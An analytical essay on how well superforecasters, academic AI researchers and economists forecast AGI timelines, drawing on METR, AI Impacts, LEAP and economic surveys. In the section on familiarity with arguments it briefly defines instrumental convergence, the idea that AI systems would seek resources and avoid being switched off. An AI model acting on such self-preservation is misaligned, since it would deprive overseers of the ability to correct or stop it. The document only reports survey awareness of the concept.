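A large revision isn't a sign of skill in itself. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. If a superforecaster expects to be more confident in AGI next year, she should be more confident now. In symbols, her current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later:

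p(now) = E[p(later)]

A well-calibrated person who gives an event probability p should have at most a p/q chance of ever raising that estimate to a higher probability q. For example, someone who says 1% should ever reach 10% no more than one time in ten.

The XPT superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and in 2026 LEAP's superforecasters gave about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. Even if we ignore the change of definition, a well-calibrated forecaster's estimate would rise that much up to half the time. The rise therefore isn't much evidence that superforecasters had been updating too slowly, though several more years of revisions in the same direction would be stronger evidence.

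LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon are a more recent test. When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to forecast the longest such horizon by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already 80% of the way from 1.5 hours to the superforecasters' median. Naam puts the same model at four hours, which would exceed every group's median.

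The question stays open until the end of December, and a later model can only raise the answer. The final answer will be weak evidence about whether experts or superforecasters forecast better, because their medians differ by six minutes. Private evidence would have helped a forecaster more than calibration on this question. METR had evaluated an early version of Mythos in March, so some people at METR and Anthropic could have known the approximate result before anyone on the panel started the survey.

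The longer forecasts are more revealing because they imply a slowdown. To go from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 by the end of 2026, the horizon would have to double roughly every seven months. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, which implies a doubling time of about 39 months after 2026, even counting to the end of 2030. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies about 20 months.

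Both groups therefore expected a sharp slowdown starting in 2027, but the experts expected a much sharper one. Some panelists may have had good reasons for this, such as doubting that METR would keep measuring longer tasks or allowing for a chance that progress would stop altogether. Medians for separate questions also don't have to describe a single path. Still, superforecasters were closer to extending the trend, the method that individuals failed to beat in the XPT. This reverses their position in 2022 and is some evidence that they had learned from it.

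Superforecasters may not all have learned the same thing about forecasting AI. GPT-5.2 quickly reached the score on hard programming problems that the median expert had forecast for 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that a quarter of superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by that year. FRI plans to identify the people who did best on such questions and see what else they believe. That would be more useful than another comparison of group medians because it would use people's records of forecasting AI itself.

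### The parts of the forecast where the skill helps

Superforecasters have their clearest advantage in predicting events outside AI labs that could delay AGI. XPT participants with longer AGI timelines mentioned wars, economic downturns and deliberate slowdowns of AI development. Questions about such events are similar to those on which IARPA tested superforecasters, especially if the deadline is near. Most AI researchers should probably defer to a good superforecaster on whether a government will restrict the largest training runs within the next year.

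Such events usually change the AGI forecast less than the technical questions do. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 if nothing disrupts AI development, and a 10% chance if something does. A researcher who puts the chance of disruption at 5% would forecast

0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 38.5%

If a superforecaster persuades the researcher that the chance of disruption is 20%, the forecast falls to 34%, a real but small improvement. If they agree on a 20% chance of disruption but disagree about the technology, with one giving AGI a 20% chance without disruption and the other 60%, their forecasts are 18% and 50%. Superforecasters have no record of being better at resolving that disagreement, and in 2022 they did somewhat worse than specialists on the most similar questions anyone has scored.

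Superforecasters can still help indirectly with AGI forecasts. A lab researcher may know what a new training result means but turn it into a badly overconfident probability, or give inconsistent figures for 2030 and 2050. A superforecaster is more likely to notice these errors and to keep revising the forecast as new results come out. This advantage grows when companies publish more of what they know, because superforecasters then have more evidence to use. It is smallest when the disagreement depends on a result that only the researcher has seen, or on whether methods that work today will stop working in the 2030s.

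## Academic researchers' technical knowledge and limited access

Academic AI researchers look well placed to judge whether today's methods can produce AGI, because that is a technical question. They usually have no stake in any one company's version of a method and can publish results showing that it fails. However, hardly any university could train a model like those that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and academics generally can't use new models until the public can.

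### Research from outside the companies

Academics' technical knowledge sets them apart from superforecasters and economists more than from lab researchers, many of whom trained in the same university departments. Academics' main advantage over lab researchers is that they can compare several companies' models and study questions that no company needs to answer.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI performs tasks from ordinary jobs. The group, based at MIT, took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings of AI's work from people with experience of those tasks. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded at more than 70%. AI was improving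 steadily across most tasks rather than suddenly on a few. If the trend continues, the group expects AI to complete most text-based tasks with success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, at a barely adequate quality.

These figures are compatible with a long timeline. If the failure rate fell from 40% to 30% in 15 months and keeps falling by a quarter every 15 months, it will be about 10% in mid-2030 and about 1% in 2040. A forecaster who thinks AGI must be that reliable can predict a fairly late date without expecting progress to stall. Lab staff who mostly watch AI write software may not have such broad evidence.

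Tech Brew (2025) reports that a survey of AI researchers supported the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning people further from AI find it more impressive. If this applied to timelines, the people closest to AI would expect the slowest progress. But in the XPT, AI specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters and were closer to the truth.

Academics' access to large-scale computing is poor and has been getting worse. According to Stanford University's AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%.

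This matters because a method that loses in a small experiment may win in a large one. Suppose method A has an error of C^−0.05 and method B has an error of 1.1 × C^−0.07, where C is computing power, measured so that a university group's whole budget is 1. At that budget, B's error is 10% higher than A's. The two methods do equally well at

C = 1.1^(1/0.02) ≈ 117

and a company with 1,000 times the university's budget would find B's error about 4% lower. The university group could look for signs of this by running smaller experiments. With a tenth of the budget, B's error would be 15% higher than A's, so B does improve faster. But it's easy to miss the difference between 15% and 10% in noisy results. An academic who reported that B was the worse method would be right about the experiment and wrong about frontier models.

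Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to reserve more of their advanced coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, academics will see even less of the evidence available to lab researchers.

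Academics also get little practice at forecasting. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic researcher's essay, explains that the field became wary of speculation after the "AI winters", when researchers had a reputation for overpromising. Academics came to value rigorous results over predictions.

### What published researchers forecast

The longest record of AI researchers' forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has run four surveys of researchers who published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the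 researchers' combined forecasts gave each a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and that 2,052 people replied. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The respondents answered in December 2024, seven months before an AI system first reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the 2042 estimate is not a good guide to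 what researchers think now.

The sample also includes many company researchers, who publish at the same venues as academics. But Portfolio reports that staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less there.

The 2042 date is hard to reconcile with the 2050 date that LEAP's experts gave, which is later even though it assumes that AGI arrives this century. The 2042 date is for AI that can do every task, including physical tasks, more cheaply than people. That is harder in most respects than meeting LEAP's definition of AGI, which is looser about physical work and cost. LEAP's requirements of a commercial release and a panel vote could add a few years. The wording may also matter, since LEAP's definition mentions "every" occupation, and AI Impacts gets much later dates when it asks about occupations.

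### All tasks or all occupations

In both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

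An occupation consists mostly of tasks, so if machines could do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. In 2023, researchers nevertheless put the date for all occupations 69 years after the date for all tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why.

The respondents' two dates together imply that machines would do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations while still being unable to do some other job. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suspects that respondents chose not to think about it too hard.

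The respondents might instead have been answering two different questions. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, provides figures that make it possible to check this explanation. Using the original method on the 2023 data, he found a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and 80% by 2110. For every occupation, it was 20% by 2051 and 50% by 2110. If permanent disruption were the only difference between the questions, its implied probability would be roughly

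1 − 0.20 / 0.50 = 60% by 2051

1 − 0.50 / 0.80 ≈ 38% by 2110

The first figure is implausibly high, and the chance that a permanent disruption has already happened can't fall over time. So the instruction about disruption can't explain the whole gap.

The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name an occupation that would be among the last machines could take over. This would have drawn their attention to the hardest cases, which people asked about every task might never have thought of. If so, the date for all tasks could be too early.

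Some respondents hurrying through the survey may have misread "full automation of labor", its name for the occupations milestone, as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey had explicitly ruled out that requirement, but even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, describes the milestone that way.

Adamczewski also found that researchers' views on occupations were polarised, with large clusters of probabilities near zero and near one for 2080 and 2100. The forecasts for tasks never split like this. Careless answers would probably have been more scattered, so the split is some evidence that researchers interpreted the occupations question differently from each other or held firmly opposed views. The 2116 date is therefore an average of two camps, and few researchers may expect a date close to it.

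A different experiment in the same survey gives clearer evidence of unstable judgement. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until machines had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of doing every task. The other half gave the probability of the same event at 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. The second group's median probability was 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years.

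LEAP's superforecasters and experts differ by only three years, much less than the effect of this change in format. A gap between an AI Impacts survey and another group's forecast may therefore not reflect real disagreement unless both groups answered the same question in the same format. Other groups' answers probably depend on the wording too, although superforecasters were more consistent than experts in the XPT. Changes between AI Impacts surveys are easier to interpret because the wording stays almost the same. Both dates have moved earlier in each survey since 2022.

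Adamczewski recommends combining the answers on tasks and occupations. His combined forecast from the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date is 26 years later than the widely quoted 2047, which comes from the same survey. He is only moderately confident that the questions belong together, and has very low confidence in combining forecasts by taking medians. A quarter of researchers gave a chance below 1% for 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

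### Forecasts of particular tasks

The 2023 survey also covered 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Academics were therefore judging companies' capabilities without seeing their unreleased work.

Researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model (adapt it with further training) on its own. AI has probably reached both milestones early, since OpenAI's agents were doing well-defined research tasks by September 2026.

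Mathematics was a bigger surprise. Solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was one of the few tasks researchers didn't expect AI to manage within ten years. OpenAI announced a solution to one less than three years later. If the proof holds up, researchers were badly wrong about a task that many of them should have understood well.

Their answers on specific tasks also fit poorly with their general forecasts. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for AI to do 32 tasks covered in both years moved one year earlier on average, while the predicted date for AI to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier. Faster progress should move distant dates more than near ones, but probably not by that much. If it brings a task that was five to ten years away one year closer, it should bring one that was 38 years away about four to eight years closer. Researchers don't seem to have based their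 general forecasts on what they knew about particular tasks.

### Doubts about current methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Researchers may find better approaches soon, so this result does not imply that AGI is far away, though it is often read that way.

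Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a smaller poll, in which Cybernews, a news site, questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Just over half (52.4%) said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% said current methods were enough and 26.2% said they might be. Yet 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. These last two groups make up 66% of the sample, so at least 18% of respondents must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years.

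Such a small poll is weak evidence about researchers in general, and it defined AGI loosely, as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Still, a person who believes that current methods will fail can expect AGI sooner than most of LEAP's panel does. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports that 69.6% of the same researchers thought a breakthrough was necessary for superintelligence, which would far surpass the best human experts.

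Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who led AI research at Meta for years, makes the best-known case against relying on language models. He argues that text captures only a small part of what people know about the world. By his rough calculation, a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of the time were trained on in text. He also thinks that systems need an internal model of the world to predict what an action will do before taking it, and that training ever larger models on text won't provide one.

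The comparison with a child probably exaggerates the problem, because much of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive and people who are blind from birth still learn to reason. LeCun's argument is also stronger against machines doing every task than against AGI as LEAP defines it, which doesn't require a body. Companies no longer train models only on text that people have written. A coding agent, for example, can learn by running a program and checking whether it works.

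A better argument for scepticism is that the methods behind companies' recent gains may not work for every occupation. Models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming, where computers can check many answers and reward the right ones. Much professional work can't be checked so easily. For example, a manager can't try a business strategy 10,000 times to see how often it succeeds. If models need this kind of feedback to become reliable, more computing power may not be enough to extend their progress in software to every other occupation.

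The MIT results are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because AI has been improving across thousands of ordinary tasks, many of them hard to check automatically. But barely acceptable work may still be far below the standard of the 90th-percentile professional in LEAP's definition, so a sceptic could accept all of the MIT findings and still expect progress to slow before AI reaches that level.

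None of these arguments depends on evidence that only academics have. LeCun had access to a frontier company's research for years, so lack of access doesn't explain his doubts. Superforecasters and economists can read the published arguments, although academics may be better at spotting technical mistakes in them. Academics probably don't have that advantage over lab researchers, whose technical training is similar.

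Sceptics would make their views easier to test if they named tasks that AI won't be able to do by a certain date. But *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* reports that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently call out of reach for long. Some sceptics may reply that they doubt AI's reliability over months of work, not its ability to do any one task. That position is reasonable, but it will take longer to test than a prediction about a benchmark.

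### Familiarity with the arguments

Under Kelly's definition, epistemic peers must be equally familiar with the arguments as well as the evidence. A person can know a great deal about machine learning without having thought much about AGI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest.

In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The experts least familiar with such ideas were the least worried about catastrophic risks. On Kelly's definition, an expert who has never encountered the main arguments about AI risk and someone who has studied them are not peers on that question, even if they are equally good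 engineers.

Academics who are unfamiliar with instrumental convergence may still know the arguments about timelines, because the concept concerns what an advanced AI system might do, not when anyone will build one. A better test for timelines would be whether researchers understand scaling laws, METR's time horizons and the argument that AI will speed up its own development. Academics would probably do better on scaling laws than most economists or superforecasters.

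Unfamiliarity with an argument may also affect people's answers less than Field's result suggests. Among AI Impacts' respondents who had given little or very little thought to the impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

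## Economists' knowledge of adoption and the definition of AGI

Economists know how slowly a useful technology can spread. For example, factories used electric motors for decades before electricity raised productivity much. Whether this knowledge helps someone forecast AGI depends on what they mean by AGI arriving.

### Three events that share a name

"AGI has arrived" could mean that AI can do most work, that it does the work at a competitive cost, or that it has had an economic impact. These could happen years apart. For example, a company might build an AI system that can do everything an accountant does but costs more than an accountant, so hardly anyone uses it. A few years later, the system might cost less, and any firm could buy it. The country might employ far fewer accountants or get far more accounting done only years after that, once firms had changed their software, contracts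 and staffing.

Most definitions of AGI specify what a system can do or whether it can do it at a competitive cost. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which concerns how well the systems perform, not their effect on the economy. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explicitly counts a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Economists don't necessarily use the term differently. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, several of whom are economists, also describes AGI by what AI systems can do.

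| Definition | What has to happen | Event |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AI outperforms people at most valuable work | Capability |
| *Levels of AGI* | AI shows the required performance, deployed or not | Capability |
| AI Impacts, every task | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Competitive cost |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals and is on sale at up to five times their cost | Competitive cost |
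| XPT, "transformative AI" | World output exceeds 115% of its previous annual peak | Economic impact |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost, even if companies still employ people to do it because of regulation or slow diffusion.

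Knowing how fast technologies spread is most useful for forecasting economic impact. Take a forecaster who expects the capability in 2035, with a standard deviation of eight years, and the impact 15 years later, with a standard deviation of ten years for the delay. If the two errors are unrelated, the standard deviation for the date of the impact is

√(8² + 10²) ≈ 12.8 years

If the forecaster learns enough economic history to halve the uncertainty about the delay, this falls to about 9.4 years, but the capability forecast remains as uncertain as before.

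AI that can do a person's work will probably reach a competitive cost long before it has much impact. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by two thirds each year. If running costs fell as quickly, a system that cost 50 times as much as a person would fall to LEAP's limit of five times a person's cost in about two years, and would match the person's cost in under four. So knowing how slowly firms adopt new technology should make little difference to a forecast on LEAP's question, and a panelist who gives a late date for that reason has answered a different question.

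Two people can also give very different AGI dates without disagreeing. A lab researcher might say 2032, meaning the year AI reaches the required capability, while an economist says 2050, meaning the year AI has visibly changed output. If both expect about 18 years between those events, their forecasts agree, and neither has a reason to change their date. To find out whether they disagree, someone has to ask them both about the same event.

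### Similar forecasts of AI, different forecasts of growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 38 superforecasters and 52 AI experts, of whom 27 worked in the AI industry and 25 in policy research. The survey took about eight hours on average. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's, and then forecast the economy under each scenario. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today, whether or not anyone had adopted it.

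On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0% chance and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. The median was 15% for AI experts and 10% for both economists and superforecasters. LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 and gave higher probabilities. The table shows medians from both surveys.

| Group | Rapid progress by 2030 (main survey) | Rapid progress by 2030 (LEAP) | Growth around 2050 if rapid (main survey) | Growth around 2050 if rapid (LEAP) |
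|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Computer scientists | not surveyed | 15% | not surveyed | 5.5% |

The growth figures are for annual US output, averaged over 2045 to 2049.

These economists aren't especially sceptical about AI. In LEAP they gave rapid progress a higher probability than computer scientists did. In the main survey the average economist gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, reports 62% for AI experts and 55% for superforecasters.

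The groups disagree more about growth. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, compared with about 13 years at 5.3%. Even so, no group's median is close to the 30% a year that some researchers have discussed. Without assuming rapid progress, economists gave a median of 2.5% for the late 2040s, close to the present rate.

The survey is a poor guide to the views of lab researchers in particular. Karger and colleagues combine industry staff with policy researchers in most of their analysis. They sent roughly 2,200 invitations to industry staff, many at well-funded start-ups, and got 27 in the sample. Participants had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so the problem with LEAP's scenario question also partly applies here.

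It's also unclear how literally economists took the rapid scenario. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, including all the work of paralegals and clerks. Yet the median economist expects white-collar jobs to make up 20% of the labour force in 2050, almost the same as now. AI experts expect 18% and superforecasters 16%. People might keep these jobs because regulations require human workers or customers prefer them. Or, as Karger and colleagues suggest, participants may have leaned too heavily on the historical data that the survey displayed prominently.

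Generative AI assisted an estimated 3.35% of US working hours in 2024. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects it to assist 62% in 2050 and the median AI expert expects 60%, while superforecasters expect only 33%. Economists and AI experts forecast nearly the same use of AI at work, so slow adoption by workers doesn't explain why they disagree about growth. They may disagree about how much output AI adds when people use it, or about work that AI does alone, which a measure of assisted hours would miss.

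### How the variance decomposition works

In 2025 Tom Cunningham compared forecasts of AI's economic effects and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics" (quoted in Karger and colleagues). He argued that people who expect little growth from AI mostly expect AI itself to progress slowly. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of their participants' forecasts into parts.

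| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Each is also unsure about growth within a scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 otherwise.

The calculation first averages the growth forecasts in each scenario, weighting each forecast by the probability its forecaster gives that scenario. A accounts for 40 of the 50 percentage points assigned to rapid progress, so A's forecast gets 80% of the weight and the average is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. The average without rapid progress is 2.24%, so the gap between the two averages, D, is 5.36 percentage points.

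The total variance then has four sources:

- **Uncertainty about effects:** each person's own variance within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. This is 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² ≈ 0.47.
- **Disagreement about effects:** the variance between A's and B's growth forecasts within the same scenario, averaged in the same way, which is about 0.19.
- **Uncertainty about capabilities:** each person's doubt about which scenario will happen. With p as the chance of rapid progress, this is the average of p(1 − p), multiplied by D², or about 4.74.
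- **Disagreement about capabilities:** the variance of p between the two people, multiplied by D², which is 0.0225 × 28.7 ≈ 0.65.

For A and B, disagreement about capabilities matters more than three times as much as disagreement about effects. The real economists are very different.

| Share of total variance | A and B | Economists, growth around 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about effects | 8% | 75.3% |
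| Disagreement about effects | 3% | 19.4% |
| Uncertainty about capabilities | 78% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about capabilities | 11% | 0.3% |

Three quarters of the variance comes from economists' own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario. Nearly all the rest comes from their disagreement about AI's effects. The result is similar when Karger and colleagues pool economists with AI experts. Disagreement about effects then accounts for 26.3% of the variance, and disagreement about capabilities accounts for 0.3%.

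It would be easy to read this as showing that economists agree about AI, and they don't. A quarter of them gave rapid progress at most 6.7%, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. This threefold difference almost disappears from the decomposition because D is so small. The published figures imply that economists on average expect rapid progress to add only about 1.4 points to growth around 2050. Going from a 6.7% chance of rapid progress to a 20% chance then raises expected growth by

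(0.20 − 0.067) × 1.4 ≈ 0.19 points

If they thought rapid progress would add 25 points, the same disagreement about AI would be worth more than three points of growth.

That may also reconcile Karger and colleagues with Cunningham. Disagreement about capabilities can dominate a debate when some participants are nearly certain of rapid progress and expect explosive growth from it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may omit industry figures with the most extreme views. They also see some merit in Cunningham's interpretation, because sceptical and optimistic economists often theorise with the same mechanisms but assume AI with very different capabilities.

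The method probably exaggerates disagreement about effects a little. Participants gave ranges for growth only in the rapid scenario and overall, so Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios. Two economists who expect the same growth from moderate progress, but differ about whether progress will be slow or moderate, therefore seem to disagree about effects. A rough estimate from the published quartiles suggests that separating the two scenarios would reclassify only about a tenth of the disagreement about effects. Participants may also have pictured different AI systems when they read the same scenario, but their written explanations suggest that they mostly adjusted it in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

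The part of the survey relevant to AGI timelines is the probability given to each scenario. Economists understand growth better than lab researchers do, but that is no reason to prefer an economist's 10% probability of rapid progress by 2030 to a lab researcher's 50%.

### The case for slow diffusion

Economists in the survey often explained their modest growth forecasts by comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the economists also mentioned how long it takes to build power plants and data centres, and how unevenly AI would help different industries.

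Historical averages partly support them. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. This is a poor estimate of how long the United States would take to adopt AGI, because it includes many low-income countries and counts from invention, when the technology may have worked badly. It's better evidence about when AGI would change the world economy.

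Industries that AI doesn't help can also limit total output. If half of all working time goes into goods and services AI can't help produce, and people want these in fixed proportion to everything else, output can at most double, even if AI produces the rest instantly and for free. In practice, people would buy more of whatever became cheaper, so the limit would be somewhat looser.

One of the lowest estimates comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which multiplies the share of work AI affects by the saving on that work. Acemoglu estimates that within ten years firms could profitably use AI for tasks worth about 4.6% of output, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%:

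0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%

Productivity would then be about 0.66% higher after a decade, adding roughly 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

That small number depends heavily on what AI can do. If AI could do tasks worth 40% of output and halve their cost, the same formula would give 20%, though it isn't reliable for changes that large. Acemoglu's estimate is about near-term AI, much of which he considers unreliable or useful only for low-value tasks. We can infer very little from it about the economic effects of AGI and nothing about when AGI will arrive.

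The broadest case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. They argue that each has its own speed limits, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so AI would take decades to transform the economy even if its abilities improved quickly. Economists may be better at estimating these delays, but anyone can read the argument and take it into account.

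### Why AI might spread faster

Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. A firm with computers and an internet connection can start using AI without rebuilding anything, whereas factories had to change their layout to get the most out of electric motors.

AGI could also help people adopt it. Firms need programmers to connect a new system to their old ones, consultants to redesign the work and trainers to teach the staff. These are mostly desk jobs, and a system that met LEAP's definition could do them. No earlier technology could do this work. But more labour wouldn't remove every delay. A hospital may still need a regulator's approval, and an insurer may want several years of accident data before it covers an AI system.

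Economists' forecasts imply a slowdown in AI adoption that is hard to explain. When a technology spreads along the usual S-shaped curve, the ratio of use to non-use grows at a constant rate. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects AI to assist 24.2% of working hours in 2030, up from 3.35% in 2024. The ratio of assisted to unassisted hours would then grow by about 45% a year to 2030, but by only about 8.5% a year from 2030 to 2050. This growth would slow just as AI became better than people at most cognitive work. The 2030 and 2050 figures are separate medians, and AI might replace some of the hours it would otherwise have assisted. Even so, economists may be assuming that AI will face the same delays as older technologies, even in a scenario where many causes of those delays are gone.

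Recent evidence on adoption is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI is unusually willing to adopt its own product, so this shows how fast adoption can be with almost no obstacles.

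Most firms have seen much less change. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, about nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

AI may have begun to affect employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, and in August 2026 they put the gap at 19%. But Karger and colleagues point to research in Denmark that found a similar fall unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may explain part of the decline.

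None of these figures show whether AI has spread slowly because firms are slow to adopt it or because it isn't good enough yet. A firm that tries an unreliable system and gives up looks the same in the data as one that would be slow to adopt a perfect system. If unreliability is the main obstacle, AGI would remove it and could spread much faster than AI has so far. Today's delays are a better guide to how fast AGI would spread if the main obstacles are regulation, liability and habit.

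### Where economics bears on capability

Economists have more to contribute to forecasts of AI capabilities when progress depends on money. AI companies pay for computing power with revenue and with money from investors who expect revenue to grow. If customers adopt AI too slowly to justify the spending, companies will train smaller models and run fewer experiments than they had planned.

Spending also can't keep growing at recent rates for long. Five large technology companies spent about $448 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly 1.5% of US output. If this doubled every year, it would reach nearly half of US output by 2030. Cunningham and colleagues list this limit among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration. Political opposition could slow the growth sooner, since developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after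 local protests.

A forecaster who thinks progress depends on rising investment should give AGI a higher annual chance in the next few years than in the late 2030s, unless AI has made the economy much bigger by then. Lab researchers may know their employer's spending plans, but economists are probably better at judging how long investors will fund them.

Progress could continue without growing investment if AI improved AI research enough. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. Diminishing returns work against the loop. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, so steady progress has needed more and more research.

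Their condition for progress to keep accelerating without any increase in outside inputs, such as staff or computing power, is

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, which measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Using Epoch AI's capability index, they put the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5. The remaining term must then exceed

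1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

This means a one-point gain on the index, such as the gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Over the 16 index points since early 2025, that comes to

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point

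They think the fourfold figure is probably too high and conclude that AI research isn't yet accelerating on its own. They also warn that the effect is probably growing, so a 16-point average could understate what the newest models add.

The threshold depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well. Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort still triples each year.

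| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

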